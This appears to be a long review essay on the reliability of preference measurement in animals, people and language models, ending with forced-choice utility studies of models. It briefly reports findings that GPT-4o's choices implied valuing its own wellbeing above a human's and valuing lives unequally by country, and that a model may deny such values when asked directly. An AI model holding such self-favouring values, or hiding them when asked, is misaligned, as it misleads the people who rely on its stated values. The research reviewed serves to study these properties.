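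Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could explain some earlier results, though they do not claim it explains all of them. In another experiment with gray jays, birds in one group had each collected about 62 raisins before the test, and those in the other group 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into a tunnel, where a jay may feel less safe, for a larger reward. In a hummingbird experiment, the birds visited the decoy, a poor flower, about a fifth of the time. This would have reduced their energy intake, which might have made them favour the richer of the other two flowers. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require repeating the experiments with intake controlled.

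A decoy that the animal can see but not eat avoids most of this problem. *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* reports an experiment that offered wild swamp wallabies two foods they liked equally and placed a third, preferred food out of reach. The third food made them more likely to switch away from the available food that was nutritionally similar to it. The wallabies couldn't eat the decoy, so its nutrients are unlikely to explain the switching.

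### Paying for information that has no use

An animal can also consistently choose an option that gives it less food. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave starlings two options, both with a 10-second wait. One delivered food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured light showed at the start of the wait whether food was coming. The other delivered food 50 per cent of the time, but its lights didn't show whether food was coming. The starlings preferred the first option, even though they couldn't use the information because they had to wait in either case.

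The six starlings chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time, and so lost 60 per cent of the food they could have had. They still almost always chose it when it gave food only 10 per cent of the time. They understood what the lights meant. When the team let them choose between the lights directly, they usually picked the one that meant certain food over those that meant a 50 per cent chance, and hardly ever picked the one that meant no food.

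Vasconcelos and colleagues think the birds were following a rule that works in the wild, where a predator that sees its prey escape can give up and hunt elsewhere. Such an animal never has to wait for food that it knows isn't coming, so it may never have evolved to take that time into account. At 20 per cent, the informative option gives food once in every five choices, or once in 50 seconds of waiting. For 40 of those seconds, the light has already shown that there will be no food. If the bird ignores those 40 seconds, the option seems to give food once every 10 seconds, while the other gives it once every 20. The informative option would still seem to give food once every 10 seconds at 10 per cent, which would explain why lowering the odds made so little difference.

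The team tested this by moving the informative light to the end of the wait. A new group of starlings then almost always chose the option that gave food on 50 per cent of trials. This shows that the birds valued getting the information early. It is weaker evidence about how the rule evolved, because an animal that disliked uncertainty might behave the same way. The birds' preference was still strong and stable, so a preference that leaves an animal with less food isn't necessarily noise or measurement error.

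### Adding options to a model's list

A language model doesn't get hungry, so researchers can change the list of options and keep everything else in the prompt the same. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay had four small open models recommend films. The models violated transitivity in 5 to 13 per cent of tests. They violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, the general principle behind the constant-ratio rule, in 30 to 59 per cent. A model can therefore be fairly consistent when it compares films in pairs but much less consistent when the list changes. However, a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question will also seem to violate independence, so researchers need to measure this random variation separately.

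In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether adding options changes the relative odds of the existing ones. They had Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text, sort banking queries, other requests and news stories into categories. On the difficult queries and requests, adding one category typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for random variation. With 255 categories, the factor was nearly three.

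Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and so helped the right one. These changes did not resemble the attraction effect. When the added category was a reworded version of the wrong answer, the probability of the right answer fell only from 66 to 64 per cent, whereas the constant-ratio rule predicts a fall to 49. This is close to how the commuter treats a second bus. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category almost eliminated the effect of the list, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

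Neither experiment measured what a model prefers. Jev's probabilities are estimates of which category is correct. A recommendation is a judgment about what suits someone else. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) defines a good recommendation as the option that best meets the user's request, and *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests whether a model can work out a person's preferences from their past choices and advise them accordingly. If a model's recommendation changes when the list grows, the model may have misjudged the user, but its own preferences need not have changed.

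The change may also be reasonable, because a list can contain information about the person choosing from it. If someone adds two bad horror films to the list they want help with, they are probably in the mood for horror. A good recommender might then suggest a better horror film that was already on the list.

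## Testing the same people and animals again, and by other methods

Researchers usually express retest reliability as the correlation between two sets of scores from the same subjects. A correlation of 1 means that the first set predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives the usual targets as 0.8 for the same test on two occasions and 0.5 for two different tests of the same thing.

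A retest correlation reflects only how subjects compare with one another. If four people rate liquorice 9, 7, 5 and 4, and later 6, 4, 2 and 1, the correlation is exactly 1, even though all four now like liquorice less. *Western Hognose Snakes (Heterodon nasicus) Prefer Environmental Enrichment* reports some evidence that the snakes' preference for the enriched side of their enclosures also shifted, growing stronger over the days of the test. If every snake had changed by the same amount, a correlation between two days would not have shown it.

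Averages can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding changes in individual answers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, analysed a US survey in which 3,712 people chose one of four answers, in 2007 and again in 2009, to say how much financial risk they would take. The average rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.83, but 41 per cent of people gave a different answer the second time, and the retest correlation was 0.47. Some probably changed their minds for good reason, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews.

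To catch both kinds of change, researchers can use an intraclass correlation, which Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, define as

ICC = V_people / (V_people + V_sessions + V_error).

V_people is the variance between individuals, V_sessions is the variance from shifts that affect everyone, and V_error is the variance from changes that differ from person to person. If V_people is 6, V_error is 2 and the group does not shift, the result is 0.75. If everyone scores two points higher the second time, V_sessions is 2 and the result falls to 0.60, while the ordinary correlation stays at 0.75.

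### How noise hides agreement

Noise also weakens the correlation between different tests. Suppose people's true appetite for risk has a variance of 4, and each test adds independent noise that also has a variance of 4. The retest reliability of each test is then 4/8, or 0.5. Two different tests would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same appetite. In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

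If the true correlation were 0.6, researchers using these two tests would see 0.3. They can use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but the estimate is very uncertain when the reliabilities are low.

A low retest correlation can come from measurement noise or from real change in preferences. Retesting after different intervals helps to separate the two, because noise lowers the correlation equally after a week or a decade, whereas real change usually lowers it further as time passes.

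### Strong effects that rank people badly

Experimenters often call an effect reliable if it appears every time they run the experiment. Hedge and colleagues point out that this can conflict with retest reliability. An effect is easiest to reproduce when everyone shows it to the same degree, but then there is little difference between people for a retest to detect.

Suppose 50 people choose between two drinks many times and take the sweeter one on 80 per cent of trials on average. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6. The average is 33 standard errors above an even split, so the group's preference is clear. But the retest reliability, the share of variance that comes from true differences between people, is 4/(4 + 36), or 0.10. In a second test, with bitter drinks, the average is 55 per cent, the true rates have a standard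 deviation of 12 points, and the noise is the same. The average is now 2.6 standard errors above an even split, but the reliability is 144/(144 + 36), or 0.80. The second test is therefore better for finding out who has the strongest preference, although the first gives clearer evidence of what people in general like.

Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower if the word names a different colour. Almost every attempt to reproduce this effect succeeds, but the retest reliability of its size was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. In another task, people saw large letters made up of small ones. They were consistently faster at identifying the large letters, but the retest reliability of the difference in speed was zero. A questionnaire about impulsiveness, designed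 to tell people apart, had a retest reliability between 0.70 and 0.91 in the same students.

One reason is that many task scores are differences between two conditions. Subtracting one reaction time from another removes a person's general speed, which is stable, and leaves the noise from both measurements. Preference scores calculated by subtracting the time spent with one option from the time spent with another could have the same problem.

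Low reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues. If two groups truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations and the test has a reliability of 0.25, noise doubles the spread of scores and the measured difference shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports tasks redesigned to address this problem, which gave reliable results for individuals in under 100 trials.

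### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

Researchers have studied appetite for risk more thoroughly in this way than perhaps any other preference. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures in a day. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about people's attitudes to risk and their willingness to take it. Eight were self-reports of how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. Nine came from tasks, most of them for real money. In one, people pumped up a simulated balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

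Task scores hardly correlated with the attitude questionnaires (0.06 on average) or even with one another (0.08). Noise explains little of this. The average retest correlations were 0.46 for the tasks and 0.68 for these questionnaires, so a task and a questionnaire that measured the same thing should correlate at about √(0.46 × 0.68), or 0.56. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures for noise and still found a clear gap between tasks and self-reports.

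Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, looked more closely at six of the tasks, using the same 1,507 people. The share of people who counted as risk-seeking ranged from zero in the balloon task to 79 per cent in a card game. Taking more risk than other people in one task was only weakly related to doing so in another, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.34. The team also fitted a model that separates how people value money, weigh probabilities and respond to losses. These components were no more consistent across tasks than the choices were. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences during the task, using different strategies in different tasks.

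Both papers draw on the same study of young adults, so neither independently confirms the other. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a broader test in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. They used a model that separates noise from gradual change, so their reliability figures are not simple retest correlations.

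| Type of measure | Agreement within type, Frey and colleagues | Retest after six months, Frey and colleagues | Agreement within type, Bagaïni and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitude | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Self-reported frequency | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Measures of different types correlated at about 0.1 or less. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, which again suggests that noise is not the main reason for the disagreement. Reliability also varied widely between measures. It was 0.91 for questions about how often people smoke and 0.18 for questions about unethical behaviour.

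Methods that resemble each other can agree much better. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between gambles and sure amounts with the values people put on the gambles, and finds the two highly correlated. It also shows why the usual comparison of percentages can mislead. Suppose everyone truly values a gamble at £3.50, but answers vary with a standard deviation of 50p in choices and £2 in valuations. Then 84 per cent of people would choose the gamble over £3, but only 60 per cent would value it above £3, even though their underlying preference is the same. Noise doesn't account for systematic preference reversals, but researchers have to work out which differences it could produce before concluding that two methods conflict.

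### Do self-reports agree because they are self-reports?

Frey and colleagues found that one general factor accounted for much of what the self-reports had in common, and that people's scores on it had a retest correlation of 0.85. They take this as evidence of a stable trait. But the factor barely showed up in the tasks, so the self-reports may agree partly because they share a format. People who think of themselves as daring may say so on every form, however they actually behave. High retest reliability can't rule this out, because a mistaken view of oneself can last for years. Bagaïni and colleagues find it unsurprising that self-report measures agree better with each other than with tasks.

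Frey and colleagues reply with evidence from research on impulsiveness. People's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while tasks correlated with those descriptions at about 0.1. Self-reports also predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks did. A habit of ticking high numbers seems unlikely to explain these results. But friends may know a person partly from what she says about herself, and impulsiveness isn't quite the same as a taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues want researchers to test risk measures against records that don't depend on self-report, such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests.

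Self-reports also have the advantage that someone rating her general willingness to take risks can draw on years of memories, whereas a task records a few minutes with an unfamiliar game. Taking more measurements can make up for some of this difference. If one question has a reliability of 0.47, the average of four equally good questions with independent noise has a reliability of 0.78. But averaging helps only if the measurements reflect the same lasting trait. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, its retest reliability hardly improved.

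### Close decisions and single answers

How often people change their answers also depends on how hard the question is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. In their second study, 82 people saw six of the pairs up to 20 times in two weeks, with the patients' positions and the order of the details varied. People gave their own most common answer at least 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on a pair, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time when a pair divided people. This measure can't fall much below 60 per cent on average, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would give their most common answer about 59 per cent of the time.

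People took longer to decide between the pairs on which their choices were less stable, and found those pairs harder. The Bradley-Terry model would predict this for two options of nearly equal worth. But statistical models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions also made significantly different predictions, so some people may have changed how they weighed the patients' features.

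If an adviser treats a single answer about risk as exact, any noise in that answer affects the advice. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models the financial details of 800 households from the survey, once with the person's 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer. For people who had changed their answer, the share of savings that the models recommended putting in stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. When the prompt was repeated unchanged, the share varied by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

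The standard statistical remedy is to move each answer towards what the person's circumstances would predict:

estimate = predicted answer + λ × (actual answer − predicted answer).

The retest correlation is 0.47, and age, wealth and other facts explain 21 per cent of the variation in answers, so λ is (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or 0.33. A change of one level in the answer should therefore move the estimate by only a third of a level. This reduces the average error, but it gives too little weight to the answer of someone who means what she says. Asking her again may be better. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected her answer. The models still responded when she confirmed a real change.

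### Individual animals over time

Biologists measure how consistent animals' preferences are by calculating repeatability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between individuals. Most of the studies are small. *Context‐dependent female preference for multiple ornaments in the bearded reedling* reports a repeatability of 0.68 for 15 females that chose twice, two weeks apart, between males with long and short beards. When house sparrows chose between two smells on consecutive days, repeatability was 0.61 for nine males and 0.32 for 11 females, according to *Olfactory Assessment of Competitors to the Nest Site*. The standard errors were 0.22 and 0.28, so the gap is not evidence that the sexes differ.

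Some preferences last much longer. In *Mate Choice in Adult Female Bengalese Finches*, females heard the songs of eight males in five tests, held three hours to 130 days apart. Different females preferred different males, but each female's pattern of preferences stayed much the same. *An Experimental Test of Condition-Dependent Male and Female Mate Choice* also changed the method between tests. Female zebra finches first pecked keys to hear males' songs, and several months later chose which of the same males to perch near. The repeatability was 0.44, so part of the preference persisted despite the delay and the change of method.

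A repeatable score may still reflect something other than preference. *Personality May Confound Common Measures of Mate-Choice* reports that females' preference scores had a repeatability of 0.33, but that how much the females explored a different apparatus predicted 18 per cent of the variation in those scores. A female that explores more may divide her time more evenly between two males each time she is tested, whichever she prefers.

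*A history-based method to estimate animal preference* (Maia and Volpato, 2016) reports a longer series of tests on fish. Each of 24 Nile tilapia spent an hour a day in a tank with four coloured compartments, and the researchers recorded its position every 30 seconds. After ten days, 19 fish had one clear favourite colour, though not all favoured the same one, and only one fish had switched favourites along the way. But the team's preference index adds up all the earlier days, so it changes slowly even if a fish's preference changes quickly. It also always identifies at least one preferred colour, so a fish swimming at random would appear to have a preference.

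A second experiment is more convincing because it used another method. In *Preference index supported by motivation tests in Nile tilapia* (Maia and Volpato, 2017), 34 fish chose between colours for a week and then spent five minutes behind transparent doors that they could push but not open. They touched the door to their favourite colour more often than the door to the colour they had most avoided. The team changed the position of the colours from fish to fish but apparently not from day to day, so some fish may have preferred a place rather than a colour.

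Rats can keep a learned preference for at least a month without practice. In *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025) trained 38 rats for 14 days with two levers, one of which gave food nine times as often as the other. They then tested separate groups after 1, 3, 8 and 32 days. The rats pressed the better lever 90, 92, 87 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively.

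Their experiments also tested a theory about how preferences change during a delay. According to the theory, animals weight each past experience by one over its age, so an experience from yesterday counts ten times as much as one from ten days ago. After another 30 days without new experience, the two are 31 and 40 days old, and the more recent one counts only 1.3 times as much. If recent events had changed a preference, the old preference should therefore return. Van Allsburg and Shahan had earlier found a partial shift of this kind in rats whose better lever became the worse one for the last two days of training.

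In the new experiments, the delay made no clear difference. When two days of reversed rewards came in the middle of training, rats chose the originally better lever 86 to 88 per cent of the time at every delay. When the levers gave equal rewards for the last two days, rats chose it 69 to 72 per cent of the time. Van Allsburg and Shahan suspect that preferences drift only after a large, recent change in rewards. Because they tested different rats at each delay, the results show that the average preference lasted, but not whether each rat kept its place in the group. Testing the same rats repeatedly would have caused another problem, because the levers gave no food during the test and the rats could have learned from that.

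### Whether choosing changes the preference

Asking people to choose may also change their preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products such as toasters, choose one of two to keep, and rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially if they had first rated the two similarly. Many later experiments found the same effect. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, and ease the discomfort by deciding it was less good than they had thought.

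Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that noise in the ratings could produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's lasting opinion of a toaster is 7 and of a radio is 5, but each time she rates one, she is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low. A quarter of the time, she will rate both at 6. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose, and she takes the toaster because she already likes it more. When she rates them again, the toaster will average 7 and the radio 5, a gap of two points, although she hasn't changed her mind about either.

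Chen and Risen set this out as a mathematical proof and tested it by having some people rank pictures twice before choosing between them. The rankings still spread apart in the direction of the choice, even though the choice came too late to have caused the spread. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi showed in 2015 that the proof needs further assumptions, but noise remains a serious problem for Brehm's design.

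The same argument applies to animals. In a 2007 experiment by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom, capuchin monkeys chose between two colours of sweet that they seemed to like equally, and then tended to prefer a third colour to the one they had rejected. Chen pointed out that monkeys with slight but fixed preferences would also do this. If a monkey chooses red over blue, only three rankings are possible, and green ranks above blue in two of them: red-green-blue and green-red-blue, but not red-blue-green.

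One solution is to stop the first choice from reflecting any preference. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic (2023) made the first choice effectively random without deceiving anyone, used lotteries with known odds, and paid people according to their decisions. In a large online experiment, they found no sign that choosing a lottery made people like it more. Choosing may therefore change preferences more for things that are hard to value, like a holiday, than for a lottery with known odds and prizes. But the experiments also differed in payment and deception, so comparing them can't show whether this explains the different results.

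### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had picked the face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

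The original choices may still have been meaningful. A person can slightly prefer one face, forget which it was, and trust that the photograph she is handed is the one she chose. But the result makes people's explanations weak evidence of what led them to choose, and the false feedback can affect their later choices. In a 2014 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people who had accepted a switched face became more likely to pick it when they saw the same pair again. The noise that Chen and Risen identified can't explain this, because it would tend to make people return to the face they first chose. Reminding people of their earlier answers before a retest, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did in their experiment with real bets, can therefore make preferences look more stable than they are.

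## Forced-choice studies of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested, for each of 23 language models, whether thousands of the model's answers fit one ranking. The model gave each answer in a new conversation, so memory of its earlier choices couldn't explain a fit. The researchers concluded that the more capable models have coherent values.

### From 500 outcomes to one scale

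The team assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they showed the model two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, at a temperature of 1, and used the 20 answers to estimate how often the model preferred one outcome to the other.

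Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the team asked about 8,965 of them, or 7 per cent. They started with random pairs and fitted a scale to the answers. They then repeatedly picked new pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few questions, asked about those and refitted the scale. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is easy to predict when two outcomes are far apart in value.

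The scale comes from the Thurstone model, in a version that gives every outcome its own average value μ and its own spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

The software has to estimate 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes. To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues counted circular choices among random triples and used the scale to predict the model's choices in random pairs they had left out of the fitting.

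For GPT-4o, the scale predicted 92.0 per cent of these held-out choices, compared with 50.3 per cent when the team replaced the model's answers with coin tosses. The largest models made circular choices in fewer than 1 per cent of triples, whereas coin tosses would produce them in 25 per cent on average.

The team also repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions and with different option labels. The resulting scales correlated highly with one another.

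### Coherence and capability

Across the models, held-out accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models also treated gambles more consistently. If a model values a 50 per cent chance of $100 by its expected utility, the gamble should fall halfway between $100 and nothing on the utility scale. The average error in these tests correlated at −0.87 with MMLU scores.

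In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This result is better evidence that the scale describes something general than the results on held-out pairs, because the answers came in a different format. But a model could match its scale by choosing the most famous painting in both formats.

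Position bias may partly explain the link with capability. Less capable models more often choose the same letter when the options are swapped. Averaging the two orders turns such a pair into a near-tie, whose outcome no scale can reliably predict. Held-out accuracy would therefore rise as this bias faded, even if the underlying rankings were no more consistent. However, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) estimated position bias separately for 20 models and still found stronger preferences in the more capable ones, so position bias is probably not the whole explanation.

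Newer models' choices also fit a scale well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, and the scales predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The lowest of the 28 results was 88.9 per cent. Capability made little difference within this group. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6 per cent, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4 per cent. The test may now be too easy to reveal differences between current models.

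### Exchange rates between lives

An exchange rate is the amount of one thing that a subject would give up for one unit of another. In an example from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with an exchange rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit.

To find exchange rates between lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes with different numbers of people from different countries. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utilities:

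U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of lives. The logarithm means that going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 10 to 20. The exchange rate between two countries is then the ratio of numbers at which their curves reach the same utility.

GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians'. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly.

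These rates depend on how much the model cares about numbers as well as on how it compares countries. Suppose a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 76 per cent of the time. If it also chooses ten American lives over one American life 76 per cent of the time, then ten American lives are worth one Japanese life. If it instead chooses ten lives over one 99 per cent of the time, the exchange rate is only about two, although its bias between the countries is the same. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a moderate bias combined with a weak response to numbers. (The example assumes equal spreads and the same a for both countries.)

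The question put to the models is also ambiguous, because it describes each outcome as an observation about the world without stating that choosing one group means letting the other die. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model may assume a different current state of the world. If a model's answers assume that doctors have already cured cancer, for example, it may rate news of a cure as having little value. Similarly, news that someone survived an illness may suggest something about a country's hospitals.

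The team tried to rule this out by specifying that the people would otherwise die, and one member told critics that the added wording had little effect on the utilities. The same researcher agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. Reasoning may correct a careless first answer, or it may help a model recognise an ethics question and give the approved response. The tenfold rate was measured from GPT-4o's immediate answers and may not predict what it would choose after reasoning. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests whether exchange rates also change with the task a model is doing.

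### Whether the scale extends to new cases

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) takes up the philosophical objection that choices are easy to represent with a utility function. The simplest form of the objection fails here, because the scale fitted to coin tosses predicted nothing. But the held-out pairs contained the same 500 outcomes as the pairs used to fit the scale, so a model that chose by name length alone would pass, like the subject that always took the option with the shorter name. To find out whether a model responds to what makes an outcome good, researchers have to change the outcome and see whether the choices change accordingly.

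Ajayi and colleagues used "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, ordered from worst to best. The middle version came from Mazeika and colleagues' list. In the example in the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

The team compared each of the seven versions in a ladder with 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. They asked each question ten times in each order, at a temperature of zero. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven percentages, which show how often the model chose each version over the statement. If the model prefers more intense happiness, the curve should never fall as the intensity increases. With 100 ladders, there were 3,000 curves for each model.

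Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5 per cent of the curves never dipped. The table shows the six models the team tested both with and without reasoning. It also gives the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which allows for occasional dips.

| Model | Never dips, no reasoning | Never dips, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
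|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

Reasoning raised the share of curves without a dip in five of the six models, with the largest increases in the three versions of GPT-5.4. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

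When the team asked models to choose between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so the dips do not come from confusion about which version is better.

### How much a dip matters

A curve fails if it dips even once, so a small error rate can produce a low score. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 61 per cent of curves would have no dips, close to the actual average. Ajayi and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a scale that predicts more than 90 per cent of choices. A model can have a rough ranking that predicts its choices for most pairs and still be unreliable about small improvements.

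A dip can also occur without the model's preferences being circular. Suppose a model chooses strong happiness over the alligator 90 per cent of the time, and stronger happiness over the alligator 80 per cent of the time. It still favours both over the alligator, so one ranking fits its majority choices. The preferences form a circle only if the percentage falls from above 50 to below 50. Some dips can occur even when choices perfectly fit a Thurstone scale of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, because a better outcome with a wider spread can lose to a poor rival more often than a worse outcome with a narrower spread.

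Ajayi and colleagues expected the objection that their main measure is too strict, so they also used a softer one. They fitted each curve with the smooth trend, always rising or always falling, that matched it best, and these trends accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. Since this measure also accepts falling trends, it shows that the curves are orderly but not that they go in the right direction. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, used to detect only upward trends, detected them in 77.2 per cent of curves. But it treats the 20 answers to a question as independent evidence. At a temperature of zero, ten answers with the options in the same order may provide little more evidence than one if the model doesn't reason.

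The team also tested whether a version's place on the ladder helped to predict choices. They fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the combinations of version and fixed statement:

log-odds of choosing the ladder version = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c,

where t is the version's place from 1 to 7, and γ_c allows for how hard the fixed statement c is to beat. They then used the formula on the remaining 20 per cent. Given one answer that chose the ladder version and one that did not, it gave the first a higher probability 91.8 per cent of the time. After the team shuffled the places on the ladder, this fell to 66.4 per cent. The order of the versions therefore clearly affected the models' choices, even in models whose curves often dipped.

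Reasoning may have improved the main score partly by making the curves flatter. A model that always chooses the alligator, whatever the happiness on offer, produces seven zeros, which count as a curve without a dip. That preference may be sensible, but the curve hardly tests it. Reasoning made significant upward trends less common in all six models in the table, as expected if it flattened the curves. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of curves without a dip and the lowest share with an upward trend, and its average curves were notably flat.

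The prediction test supports the same conclusion. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 93.3 to 95.4 per cent, but the score with shuffled places rose more, from 67.5 to 70.5, so the advantage from knowing the real order shrank slightly, from 25.8 to 24.9 points. The advantage grew from 23.9 to 26.4 points in Nano and from 18.4 to 22.2 in the full GPT-5.4. These changes are small compared with the gains of 17 to 33 points in the share of curves without a dip.

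Opus 4.6 wrote the test's ladders, people revised 35 of them, and GPT-5.5 checked all 146. The team kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 put its seven versions in the intended order and chose the better version in at least 95 per cent of paired questions. This selection partly explains the high accuracy within ladders. Opus 4.6 scored highest on the ladders it had written, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored almost the same, so writing them probably gave Opus 4.6 no large advantage.

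A third check gave more worrying results. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step on a ladder cleanly improved the intended property, and only nine of the 146 ladders passed on every step. The team dropped 22 clear failures and kept the other 115 as inconclusive, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders had a step that GPT-5.5 did not clearly approve. Some dips may occur because neighbouring versions hardly differ or because they also differ in something other than the intended property. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and propose asking people whether they can tell the versions apart.

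The comparison between topics is weak for a similar reason. When models answered without reasoning, the curves had no dips 68 per cent of the time for outcomes about life and species, but only about 40 per cent of the time for religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that the models have absorbed people's disagreements about religion and freedom from their training text. But only one ladder was about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the scales predicted choices best for religion.

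Models are also inconsistent when they give numerical answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' answers to different kinds of questions about value were consistent with a single utility measured in dollars. No model passed all the tests. The disagreements were often large compared with the price of the product, and some reversed which offer a model preferred. The study did not compare numerical answers with forced choices, so the inconsistencies may arise because models are worse at putting a number on a preference than at choosing.

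### Always answering "A"

Position bias can lead a language model to favour an option's letter as well as its place. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use such answers to express indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders.

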